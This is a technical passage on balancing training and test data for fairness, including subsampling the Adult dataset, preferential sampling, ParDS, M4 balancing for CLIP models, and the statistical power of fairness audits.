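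A smaller share of women may do less harm than expected. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from several training sets, including a version of Adult, and found that the difference in true positive rates between groups hardly changed. The effect was larger in a medical dataset where the disadvantaged group made up nearly half of the training examples. These results only indirectly support cutting low-earning women, which changes the women's base rate as well as their number.

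Keeping the same number of examples for every combination of label and group becomes impractical when positive labels are rare. Karagoz (2025) cites public fraud datasets in which 0.172%, 1.10% and 5.96% of the records are fraudulent. At the lowest rate, this method would keep only 0.34% of the data even if the fraud cases were split evenly between two groups. Karagoz instead searches over a grid of label and group ratios for a compromise between fairness and accuracy.

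### Which examples to discard

Researchers usually discard examples at random within each cell, so the cell's mix of ages, occupations and education changes only by chance.

Discarding examples selectively instead of at random changes the mix of people within a group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 low-earning women have a degree, and only 280 of the 1,000 will be kept. A random draw keeps about 56 women with degrees, still 20%. If the women who look most like high earners are discarded first, all 200 with degrees may go. Every woman with a degree in the remaining data is then a high earner, and a model could learn that a degree guarantees a woman a high income. In a test set, the same choice would remove the hardest cases and inflate the model's score.

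Kamiran and Calders proposed two resampling methods, one random and one selective. Both duplicate some examples and discard others, so the training set can keep its size, base rate and group shares. Both methods multiply the size of each cell by its weight for joint balancing, which is the ratio of expected to observed examples, so cells with a ratio below 1 shrink and those with a ratio above 1 grow.

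| Cell | Observed | Expected | Ratio | What preferential sampling does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high | 9,918 | 7,813 | 0.79 | Removes the 2,105 with the lowest scores |
| Men, low | 22,732 | 24,837 | 1.09 | Duplicates the 2,105 with the highest scores |
| Women, high | 1,769 | 3,874 | 2.19 | Duplicates all, and adds a third copy of the 336 with the lowest scores |
| Women, low | 14,423 | 12,318 | 0.85 | Removes the 2,105 with the highest scores |

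Uniform sampling draws the expected number from each cell at random. It draws with replacement, so even a cell that shrinks will contain duplicates. On Adult, it would never draw about 38% of the people, so the new dataset would have 48,842 rows but only about 30,400 different people.

Preferential sampling trains a model, such as naive Bayes, to score how likely each person is to have a positive label. It then discards or duplicates the people closest to the decision boundary, which are the positives with the lowest scores and the negatives with the highest. After duplicating someone, it moves both copies to the back of the queue so that it duplicates someone else next.

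Preferential sampling chooses borderline cases because discrimination is most likely to have decided the outcome there. If an employer favours men, a weak male candidate may get a job he would otherwise have narrowly missed, and a strong female candidate may narrowly miss one. The method removes such people and duplicates the weak female candidates who were hired and the strong male candidates who were not. This is a plausible guess about who was treated unfairly, but the scores can't confirm it. For example, a low-earning woman may have a high score only because the dataset leaves out something that affects her income.

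In Kamiran and Calders's experiments on Adult, preferential sampling reduced a decision tree's selection-rate gap from 16.48 points to 3.32 and lowered its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. It reduced the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11 for a method that classifies each person by the seven most similar people in the training data. Uniform sampling gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap.

*Fair Overlap Number of Balls (Fair-ONB)* (2024) undersamples where classes or groups overlap, on the grounds that equal frequencies alone don't always lead to equal performance. Some practitioners instead discard examples that score low on a measure of their value to a model. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) found that this can change the balance of attributes unpredictably and may remove more people from groups that are already small. Anyone who does this to a balanced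 dataset should therefore recount the cells afterwards.

### Removing only part of the dependence

Bringing the base rates closer together, without making them equal, may be enough. US employment guidelines, for example, generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Applying that threshold to the labels in Adult would allow the women's base rate to be 80% of the men's, compared with 36% in the full data. If the overall base rate and the share of women must stay the same, this tolerance raises the number of people kept from 22,300 to about 26,000. If only high-earning men can be removed, it keeps just 807 of the 7,130 who would otherwise be discarded.

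Approximate independence can also preserve accuracy. *Capuchin* (2019) describes a system that repairs training data with as few insertions and deletions as possible. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) reports that its repairs of the Adult dataset reduced discrimination about as much as removing sex and every feature through which sex should not influence the prediction, but with much higher accuracy. It attributes the higher accuracy to enforcing independence only approximately.

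González-Zelaya, Salas and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising fairness through parametrised data sampling*, turn the amount of correction into a setting that can be tuned. Their method, ParDS, uses a number d, normally between −1 and 1, to set a target base rate for each group:

- favoured group: (F + U)/2 + d(F − U)/2
- unfavoured group: (F + U)/2 − d(F − U)/2

F and U are the original base rates of the favoured and unfavoured groups. At d = 1 nothing changes, at d = 0 the two base rates are equal, and at d = −1 they are swapped. The undersampling version reaches the targets by discarding positives from the favoured group and negatives from the unfavoured group. On the full Adult table, it would keep the following numbers of people.

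| d | Men's base rate | Women's base rate | People kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | 10.9% | 48,842 |
| 0.5 | 25.5% | 15.8% | 41,723 |
| 0 | 20.7% | 20.7% | 37,214 |
| −0.577 | 15.0% | 26.3% | 33,492 |
| −1 | 10.9% | 30.4% | 31,344 |

ParDS removes people from two cells, so halving the gap with it keeps almost exactly as many people as eliminating the gap by removing only high-earning men.

González-Zelaya and colleagues choose d by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which value to try next. Each trial resamples the training data, trains a model and measures how far the ratio between the groups' selection rates is from 1. The table shows their results for logistic regression on Adult, averaged over 100 random splits into training and test data. Recall is the true positive rate, and SMOTE creates artificial examples from similar real ones.

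| Resampling method | Best d | Women's selection rate ÷ men's | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.295 | 85.0% | 59.0% |
| Undersampling | −0.577 | 1.008 | 83.2% | 43.0% |
| Oversampling | −0.608 | 1.005 | 83.1% | 42.5% |
| SMOTE | −0.825 | 0.966 | 83.3% | 49.3% |
| Preferential sampling | 0.178 | 1.023 | 83.1% | 48.2% |

With undersampling, the best setting goes well past independence and gives women a higher base rate than men in the training data. The test data still contain the dependence, so a model that satisfies equalized odds selects more men. To equalize the selection rates, the training data have to push the model toward selecting more women. Preferential sampling needs less correction, and its best setting leaves men with a slightly higher base rate, presumably because each borderline example has more influence on the model.

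Undersampling reduces accuracy by 1.8 points, which is roughly a fifth of the model's advantage over predicting a low income for everyone, a rule that is already right about 76% of the time. The model also correctly identifies 43% of the high earners instead of 59%. But undersampling and training together took 35% less time than training on the full data.

*Fairness-Aware Data Preprocessing for Classification Tasks* (González Zelaya, 2022) also tested ParDS on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, and on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. On all three datasets, every resampling method could bring each of three fairness ratios to 1, and accuracy fell by less than 4% even at the strongest correction. Results were less regular on COMPAS and German Credit because these datasets are smaller.

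However, the three ratios needed different values of d. Equal selection rates required the most correction, and equal true positive rates required less. The third ratio compares how many people the model selects when everyone is recorded as belonging to the unfavoured group with how many it selects when everyone is recorded as belonging to the favoured group. It required the least correction because a model satisfies it by ignoring the attribute, even if it still uses proxies. The best d also depends on the model. With preferential sampling on Adult, it was −0.18 for a decision tree and −1.15, outside the normal range, for naive Bayes.

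ParDS stops working when a simple model can separate the labels perfectly. Suppose everyone above a certain score has a high income and everyone below it has a low one. Discarding people on either side then doesn't change the best threshold. González Zelaya confirmed this on artificial data with base rates of 90% and 10%. The better a single feature separated the labels, the less resampling changed the predictions. Assigning some of the labels at random made resampling effective again.

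This kind of tuning is suitable only for training data. If someone adjusted a test set until a model's selection rates matched across groups, the test would depend on that model, and the attribute and label would usually not be independent in the test set.

### A procedure for subsampling

1. Separate the training and test data before discarding anything, and choose a design for each. A common choice is to subsample only one of them.
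2. Count the four cells. If any cell is empty, no subset that still contains both groups and both labels can be independent.
3. Choose the share of women, w, and the base rate, p. For the largest possible subset, skip to step 5 and cut only the smaller of the two overrepresented cells, keeping a fraction of it equal to 1 divided by the odds ratio (or the odds ratio itself, if that is below 1).
4. Work out the share that each cell needs, divide the cell's count by that share, and take the smallest result as the total size. Multiply the total by each share to get the four target counts.
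5. Round the target counts down to whole numbers.
6. Shuffle each cell with a recorded random seed and keep the target number of examples, without replacement.
7. Count the cells again, and compare the features within each cell before and after. Large differences suggest that the discarding was not random.
8. For partial removal, set a separate base rate for each group in steps 3 and 4. If the amount of correction is tuned, choose it on validation data that play no part in the final test.

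## Balancing several attributes and many labels at once

Sex and income give four cells in Adult. Each further attribute or label multiplies the cell count by the number of values it can take, so adding the five race categories gives 20. Ten yes-or-no labels that can occur together have 1,024 combinations, so splitting them by two sexes gives 2,048 cells. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) describes census data from Hawaii and Maine in which 14 protected attributes define over 400,000 times more groups than there are people.

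### Sex, race and income in Adult

*Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues, 2022) breaks the Adult dataset down by sex, race and income. The counts add up to 45,222 people, the size of the dataset without the 7% of records with missing values.

| Race category | Men, high | Men, low | Men's base rate | Women, high | Women, low | Women's base rate |
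|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,752 | 18,268 | 32.4% | 1,455 | 10,428 | 12.2% |
| Black | 408 | 1,736 | 19.0% | 126 | 1,958 | 6.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 304 | 563 | 35.1% | 65 | 371 | 14.9% |
| American Indian | 39 | 230 | 14.5% | 14 | 152 | 8.4% |
| Other | 36 | 191 | 15.9% | 9 | 117 | 7.1% |

An equal-cell design can keep only nine people per cell, because the "Other" category has only nine high-earning women. That leaves 180 people, or 0.4% of the data. The next table compares this with less restrictive designs. In each row, income is independent of every combination of the attributes named.

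| Attributes | Cells | Rarest cell | Equal cells | Original shares | Largest independent subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 4 | 1,669 | 6,676 | 20,723 | 38,372 |
| Sex and race (white or not) | 8 | 214 | 1,712 | 13,886 | 37,547 |
| Sex and race (five categories) | 20 | 9 | 180 | 11,032 | 37,439 |

Adding race shrinks the equal-cell dataset by 97% but the largest independent subset by only 2%. A subset that keeps the original group shares and overall base rate shrinks by an intermediate amount. Its size is limited by the group with the lowest base rate, Black women, rather than by the rarest cell. Their 126 high earners must make up 24.8% of the Black women who remain, so only 508 of the 2,084 can stay, and every other group has to shrink by the same proportion.

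Finding the largest independent subset means choosing one base rate for all ten groups. Groups above that rate lose high earners, and groups below it lose low earners. The best choice is always the existing rate of one of the groups, because the subset's size is a convex function of the chosen rate between any two neighbouring group rates, and so is largest at one end. In Adult the best rate is 12.2%, that of white women. This subset keeps all the white women but only 1,029 of the Black women. It still has only nine high-earning women in the "Other" category, too few to say much about how a model treats them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured.

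Merging categories makes the rarest cell larger. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) merged every race category in Adult except "White" so that all its subgroups would contain enough data. With this merger, the equal-cell design keeps 1,712 people instead of 180, but it doesn't balance income within each of the merged categories. Half of the non-white men in the new dataset have a high income, yet on average the rate is 65% among the Asian men and 45% among the Black men.

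The loss of data can be noticeable even without many attributes if few examples have the necessary annotations. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) used chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, where only 4,862 images were annotated for whether the patient had a pacemaker. Balancing these by disease and sex left 3,225.

### Why separate balancing is not enough

Balancing each attribute against the label separately, such as sex and then race, requires far fewer conditions than balancing every combination of attributes against it. With ten binary attributes and a binary label, the separate approach requires 10 conditions and the combined approach requires 1,023. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2024) calls the separate approach non-intersectional and the combined approach intersectional.

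Separate balancing can miss a strong dependence. Suppose a dataset has 100 people in each combination of sex and race, with these base rates:

| | Race 1 | Race 2 | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Women | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In a dataset of 400 people, with 100 in each of four groups defined by sex and race, the label is independent of sex and of race separately but not of their combination. Guessing the label from either attribute alone is right half the time, while guessing from both is right 60% of the time. Removing this dependence means cutting the more common label in each group from 60 people to 40, which leaves 320 people.

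*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme version in which a model selects every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the model selects half of each sex and half of each race, even though it selects either everyone or no one in each combination. Kearns and colleagues also found that standard machine-learning methods can produce similar violations on real data.

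In Adult the problem is small, at least when race has only two categories. Removing high-earning men until sex and income are independent leaves a base rate of 12.0% among white people and 7.6% among everyone else, so race still needs balancing. Removing high-earning white people next equalizes the rates by race but makes the rates by sex differ slightly again, at 7.5% for men and 7.7% for women. The rates for all four combinations of race and sex then lie between those two figures. Balancing one attribute at a time works here because a man's odds of a high income are about 3.4 times a woman's among white people and 3.5 times among everyone else. If those ratios had differed widely, separate balancing would have left a pattern like the one in the table above.

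### The M4 algorithm

Counting cells is impractical for web photographs, which may show any of hundreds of occupations and objects. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang et al., 2024) introduces Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), an algorithm that works with averages instead. It addresses representation bias, where a group's share of the data differs from a chosen target, and association bias, where a label is more common in one group than outside it.

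Let s be 1 if an example belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise, let y be 1 if it has a certain label, and let π be the target share of the group. M4 gives each example a weight q and requires, for every group and every pairing of a group with a label,

- |E[q(s − π)]| ≤ ε_R
- |E[q(s − π)y]| ≤ ε_D

where E is the average over the data and the two ε values are small tolerances. If both tolerances are zero, the condition without y makes the group's share of the weighted data exactly π. The condition with y makes its share of the examples with the label π as well. For instance, women would have to make up half of all the people kept and half of the high earners kept. They must then also be half of the low earners, so sex and income are independent and their covariance in the weighted data is zero.

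With 2 gender groups and 100 occupations, M4 has 202 such conditions, whereas a full table would have more than 10³⁰ cells. M4 needs far fewer because it checks each group against each label separately. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe gender and occupation as lists of yes-or-no variables and write that zero correlation implies independence. That is true of each pair of entries but not of their combinations, so the 60% and 40% example would satisfy M4's conditions. Since M4 allows overlapping groups, a user could add "Black women" as a group, which would add another condition for every label.

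A plain subsample requires each q to be either 0 or 1. Choosing such a subset is NP-hard, a result for which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020), so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. A two-by-two table is easy because the examples in each cell are interchangeable, so only four counts matter. When examples have many overlapping labels, discarding one example may help satisfy one condition but make several others harder to satisfy.

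M4 therefore lets q be any number between 0 and 1 and treats it as the probability of keeping the example. The resulting subsample meets the conditions on average. With a billion images the random error is tiny, but it would matter in Adult's rarest cell, which has only nine women.

To choose the probabilities, M4 minimizes

½E[u(q − η)²] + V × (total violation of the conditions)

while keeping the average of q equal to η, the share of the data to keep. The squared term keeps each probability close to η, especially for examples with a high utility u, which could measure image quality. A condition adds to the total violation only by the amount that it exceeds its tolerance, and V determines how heavily violations count.

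The algorithm processes one example at a time and stores two numbers for each condition, which act as penalties for violating it in either direction. If the engineers kept so far include too many men, the penalty on male engineers rises, so the algorithm becomes less likely to keep male engineers and more likely to keep female ones. With 2 groups and 100 occupations, it stores only 405 numbers, however many images there are. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that it converges, but their upper limit on the number of examples it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of labels, so doubling the labels multiplies the limit by 16.

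### When the conditions cannot all hold

The penalties are soft because some sets of conditions cannot all be met. For example, keeping 90% of the 45,222 people in Adult and making half of them women would take about 20,350 women, but the dataset has only 14,695. If half the people kept are women, the subset can contain at most 65% of the dataset, even without a condition on race.

Enforcing a single independence condition can also remove too much data when one combination of values has very few examples. In Adult, almost everyone recorded as a "husband" is a man, so making sex independent of that value would remove nearly all the husbands.

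In such cases M4 still returns a set of probabilities, but some dependence remains. If the conditions can't all be met, a larger V doesn't change that. The user can lower η, relax the tolerances, change the target shares or drop some conditions. Either way, the user should measure the remaining dependence in the subsample.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set η to 90% for their web data, the highest value at which the conditions could still be met. This is much higher than the rates in most of the Adult designs, probably because many web images show no people and so have no gender to balance. In one demonstration on these data, the targets were only 12% images of men and 12% images of women.

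### What M4 did to CLIP models

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used M4 to train over 150 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP can then classify a new image by comparing it with the name of each possible label. They trained each model on a billion image-caption pairs from WebLI, a dataset collected from the web, and varied the models' size and when in training they introduced balanced data.

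The images had no labels for gender or occupation, so the researchers inferred each attribute twice, from the image with a classifier and from the caption with a keyword search. They kept the two sources separate and balanced gender against occupation for every pairing of sources, because merging the sources can hide correlations. In a constructed example with eight image-caption pairs, gender and occupation are uncorrelated if an attribute counts as present whenever either source detects it. But the correlation is about 0.58 within the images alone and −0.6 within the captions alone, so a model could learn both associations.

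The experiments compared the original data with two balanced versions. The first balanced gender and removed its correlation with occupation. The second also removed gender's correlation with about 40 proxies suggested by a language model, such as "briefcase", "computer" and "helmet". Proxies were added because a model might still associate pilots with men if cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

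To measure representation bias, the researchers had the models classify 8,000 ImageNet images as "man" or "woman". A model without evidence of gender should favour neither. Balancing brought the average closer to even, and adding proxies brought it closer still, particularly in models that had large internal representations and were trained on a lot of data.

Association bias is the difference in how strongly a model links an occupation with images of men and with images of women. Balancing reduced this bias too, but adding proxies made the results worse than balancing gender and occupation alone. The researchers think the extra conditions conflicted with the original ones when M4 couldn't satisfy them all. They also note that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can, in theory, strengthen a dependence. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

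Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last, even if they made up only 10% of training, so fine-tuning an existing model on balanced data was effective. This also implies that a short period of further training on unbalanced data can bring the bias back. Association bias, however, changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that came first or last. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend using balanced data from the start.

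None of this made the models noticeably worse at recognising gender when a task required it. A useful model needs this ability, for example to distinguish a caption about a father from one about a mother.

### The loss in retrieval

Balancing improved the CLIP models' average accuracy at classifying images but made them worse at retrieval, or finding the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The cause was a change in the subject matter of the data. After balancing, the label "adult" appeared about 25% less often among the objects detected in the images. This hardly affects a benchmark like ImageNet, where most images have no human-related label, but it matters more for COCO, a common retrieval benchmark in which about 40% of the images have captions that mention people.

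Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this explanation by discarding images and captions of people at random, without balancing anything. The more they discarded, the better the models classified and the worse they retrieved, as with M4. When they instead kept the examples and replaced words such as "female" and "gentleman" with neutral ones, model quality changed much less. So the drop in retrieval came largely from training on fewer examples of people, and it doesn't show that the models needed gender stereotypes to match captions.

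The loss disappeared in a later comparison that used SigLIP, a related model with a different training objective. The researchers first removed pairs whose image and caption matched poorly, then trained one version on the remaining data and another on a balanced subsample, with proxies included. To measure association bias, they showed the model a man and a woman and asked which one had a given occupation. The bias figures below are the largest percentage-point gap for any occupation between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

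| Measure | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy without extra training | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, correct caption among top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, correct image among top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |

FairFace and UTKFace contain photographs of faces, while MIAP shows people in everyday scenes. A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 means about 65%. Balancing therefore reduced the worst association but left most of it. Wang and colleagues had already found in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019) that balancing has limited effects in image recognition.

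The gains in quality are small, and the results have no error bars. SigLIP also differed from the earlier models in its training objective, its filtered data and its ten times longer training. The comparison shows that balancing need not harm retrieval, but it doesn't show which of these changes prevented the harm.

Google DeepMind later used M4's filtering for SigLIP 2, a family of models trained on a dataset of 10 billion images. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that representation bias in one model size fell from 35.5% to 7.3%. The older model had linked random images with "men" rather than "women" more than 85.5% of the time. However, SigLIP 2 also had new training objectives and a more multilingual mix of data, so M4 may account for only part of the improvement. Tschannen and colleagues give no figure for the association between gender and occupation, and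 they found little or no improvement in the accuracy gaps between income levels and between world regions.

M4 also works on tabular data. On the Adult dataset, it reduced a small neural network's selection-rate gap between the sexes from 18.6 points to 9.1, while the error rate rose from 14.5% to 15.6%. Another method that edits the training data had a similar result, with a gap of 8.3 points and an error rate of 15.4%. M4's advantage is that it can handle many overlapping groups and labels.

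### Other ways to select under several constraints

*Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search* (2026) presents a method that selects an exact number of examples from each group while making the two most similar selected examples as different as possible. The method places no condition on labels, but someone could treat each combination of attributes and label as a group and choose quotas that make the attributes and label independent. The subset would favour unusual examples, so the features within each group would no longer be typical of the original data.

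In *Fair Wasserstein Coresets*, Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues replace a dataset with a much smaller set of weighted artificial examples that resembles it as closely as possible. Each group's share of each label must be within a chosen percentage of a target. For fixed groups and labels, these conditions are linear in the weights, which makes them far easier to handle than yes-or-no choices about which examples to keep. Adult's ten combinations of sex and race would need 40 such conditions. Because the examples are artificial, the result is better suited to training than to testing.

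Other researchers change the training method instead of the data. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns against simply treating every intersection as a new protected attribute, because the number of intersections grows exponentially and many contain few examples. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) considers only sufficiently large subgroups and their unions. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* gives more weight during training to disparities that are too large for chance to explain easily.

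A minimum cell size could also be useful when subsampling. If an equal-cell version of Adult included only race categories with at least 50 people in every cell, it would cover the white, Black and Asian categories and keep 65 people in each of 12 cells, for 780 people in total instead of 180. But it would leave out all 788 people in the two smallest categories.

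## What the discarded examples cost in statistical power

The gap between men and women measured on a test set is an estimate. For the same model, it would differ slightly on another sample from the same population, and it varies more when samples are smaller. How much discarding examples reduces statistical power depends less on the number discarded than on which combinations of attribute and label they come from and which metric is used.

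### The standard error of a gap

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Suppose a model correctly identifies each high-earning woman with probability r, and the test set contains n such women. The share it gets right then has variance r(1 − r)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that variance. Miller (2024) uses this formula for language models' test scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assuming that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a much larger population of possible questions. Using it here requires the same assumption about the people in the test set.

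The men and the women in a test set are different people, so the errors in their two rates are independent and the variances add:

- Standard error of the true positive gap = √(r₁(1 − r₁)/a + r₂(1 − r₂)/c)
- Standard error of the false positive gap = √(f₁(1 − f₁)/b + f₂(1 − f₂)/d)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the true positive rates for men and women, and f₁ and f₂ are the false positive rates. As before, a and b count the men with high and low incomes, and c and d count the women in the same way. Each gap depends on only two of the four cells.

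Researchers usually call a gap significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no gap. Power is the probability that a real gap produces a significant estimate. If the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, power is about 50%. Reaching 80% power requires a true gap 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) also gives this figure.

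The next table treats all of Adult as a test set for a model that was trained on other data and has a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.08 for both sexes. Errors and detectable gaps are in percentage points.

| Design | People kept | Error, true positive gap | Detectable | Error, false positive gap | Detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 48,842 | 1.26 | 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
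| Equal cells | 7,076 | 1.65 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| Original shares | 22,300 | 1.42 | 4.0 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Fewer high-earning men | 41,712 | 1.49 | 4.2 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Fewer low-earning women | 38,474 | 1.26 | 3.5 | 0.46 | 1.3 |

The equal-cell design discards 85% of the data, but the error on the true positive gap rises by less than a third because all 1,769 high-earning women stay. Even with unlimited high-earning men, that error would still be 1.16 points. The error on the false positive gap triples because that gap depends on the two large cells of low earners, which lose most of their members.

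The largest subset does not always give the most precise estimates. Discarding high-earning men keeps almost twice as many people as the original-shares design but estimates the gap in true positive rates slightly less precisely. Someone who cares only about true positive rates can discard low-earning women without losing precision.

A larger error makes unfairness easier to miss. If the model's false positive rates really differed by 1.5 points, a test on the full table would almost always detect the gap, while a test on the equal-cell version would detect it only about 38% of the time. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fairness metric should never improve merely because someone dropped data. Treating "no significant gap" as "fair" breaks this rule. The paper describes an alternative test that presumes a model is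 unfair until the data show that it performs well enough for every group, so discarding examples makes the test harder to pass.

With several attributes, the standard errors can become too large for any useful comparison. The equal-cell version of Adult with five race categories has nine people per cell. Comparing the true positive rates of two such cells gives a standard error of about 23 points, so only a gap of about 65 points or more could be detected reliably. The standard error formula is also unreliable with so few people. Merging the race categories into two gives 214 people per cell and lowers the detectable gap to 13 points.

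Published audits sometimes rely on cells nearly as small. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true positive rates by race in hospital data using 43 readmissions for one group and 31 for the other. If both rates were near 60%, the standard error of their difference would be 11.5 points. Those readmissions came from 38 and 24 patients, and repeated visits by one patient carry less information than visits by different people. Miller found that accounting for related questions in a reading test tripled the standard error.

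The selection-rate gap is usually less noisy because it uses everyone in each group. On the full Adult table, its error would be 0.36 points. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) found it the most stable of three gender gaps in small samples and recommends it for such samples. But in an equal-cell test set, it is the average of the true positive gap and the false positive gap, which can cancel out. A model can have no selection-rate gap even if it misses more high-earning women than high-earning men and wrongly selects more low-earning women than low-earning men.

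### Effective sample size

Reweighting discards nobody, but unequal weights make an average noisier, because the result depends more heavily on a few examples. Kish's formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, expresses this as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each example's weight. If all the weights are equal, the effective size is the actual size.

Reweighting Adult to balance it at its original shares gives an effective sample size of about 45,600, while subsampling keeps 22,300 people. Reweighting to equal cells requires more extreme weights and gives an effective sample size of about 20,500, while subsampling keeps 7,076 people.

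Kish's formula assumes that every example is equally noisy. The hypothetical model misclassifies 40% of high earners but only 8% of low earners, and the high-earning women have the largest weights. The effective size for this model's overall accuracy with the original shares is therefore closer to 43,000. The standard error is 0.16 points with reweighting and 0.23 with subsampling.

Reweighting does not make the true and false positive gaps less precise. Everyone in a cell has the same weight, which cancels in the cell's rate, so the errors stay at 1.26 and 0.29 points. If the full data and the model's predictions are already available, precision is a reason to reweight a test set rather than subsample it.

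### When only 512 examples are affordable

The case for equal cells is much stronger when the number of examples is fixed in advance. Running a large model or asking experts to check its answers can be expensive. Suppose the budget covers 512 people, the size of the test sets in one 2026 study. A random draw from Adult would include about 104 high-earning men and 19 high-earning women, and the number of high-earning women would usually vary between 11 and 27 by chance.

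| Test set of 512 people | High-earning women | Error, true positive gap | Detectable | Error, false positive gap | Detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | About 19 | 12.3 | 34.6 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Equal cells | 128 | 6.1 | 17.1 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

Making the cells equal in size halves the error on the true positive gap and raises the error on the false positive gap only slightly. A random draw would need about 2,080 people to measure the true positive gap as precisely. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tests language models on this kind of sample, drawn from the Adult dataset with equal numbers of people for each combination of race and income.

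Even so, 512 people are too few to detect anything but a large gap in true positive rates. Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they detect. To be significant, an estimate has to exceed 24 points in the random draw and 12 points with equal cells. If the true gap is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction will therefore overstate it, by a factor of more than two in the random draw.

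Unequal cells sometimes give a smaller error than equal ones. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of examples in proportion to the standard deviation of the metric in that group. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% for men and 50% for women, and the test includes 256 high earners. The best split is 114 men and 142 women, but it reduces the error only from 5.66 to 5.63 points, so an equal split is a safe choice when nobody knows the rates beforehand. A test that measures only true positive rates can use only high earners, which would lower the error in the table from 6.1 points to 4.3.

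All of this requires knowing the labels before choosing the examples. An auditor who is paying to find out people's incomes can choose how many men and women to include, but not how many high earners. Singh and colleagues' formula covers this case because it divides the variance of a group's true positive rate by the group's base rate. For Adult, it gives a sample of about 192 men and 320 women, of whom about 58 and 35 would be high earners. The error on the gap in true positive rates is then 10.5 points, compared with 12.3 for a random draw and 6.1 for equal cells.

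Singh and colleagues also show how much the required sample size depends on the metric. They trained an income model on more recent US census data and compared its results for white and Black people. With the best split, detecting a 9-point gap in selection rate required 855 people, while detecting an 11-point gap in true positive rate required 1,379.

Someone who can't get more examples may still be able to reduce the noise. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference in their scores on each question, because both models tend to find the same questions hard. In an example where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance by a third. The same approach can help when comparing a model's gap before and after an attempt to make it fairer. It doesn't help when comparing men with women, since the two groups contain different people.

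For language models whose answers vary, Miller also suggests asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example with 198 questions, averaging 10 answers per question instead of using 1 reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition helps less and less, because it can't remove the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

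### Why absolute gaps are too large

Many papers report the size of a gap without its sign. This biases the estimate upward, because random errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. If the true gap is zero, the signed estimate averages zero, but its absolute value averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard errors.

A model that treats men and women identically would show an average absolute gap in true positive rate of 9.9 percentage points on random test sets of 512 people, and 4.9 points on equal-cell sets of the same size. It would look fairer on the equal-cell sets only because the estimate is less noisy. On the full Adult dataset, subsampling to equal cells makes the same model look less fair, raising its average absolute gap in false positive rate from 0.23 points to 0.73.

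The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap grows, from about 0.17 standard errors when the true gap is one standard error to about 0.02 when it is two. When there are only two groups, reporting the signed gap with its standard error avoids this bias.

With more groups, researchers often report the difference between the best and worst group, which has a larger bias. If a model performs equally well for every group and the groups are the same size, this difference averages 1.1 times the standard error of one group's rate for two groups, 2.3 times for five and 3.1 times for ten. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found an upward bias in all six summary measures it examined. Dividing 5,000 simulated people into more groups increased the bias, so a model could seem less fair across languages than across age groups simply because there were more languages.

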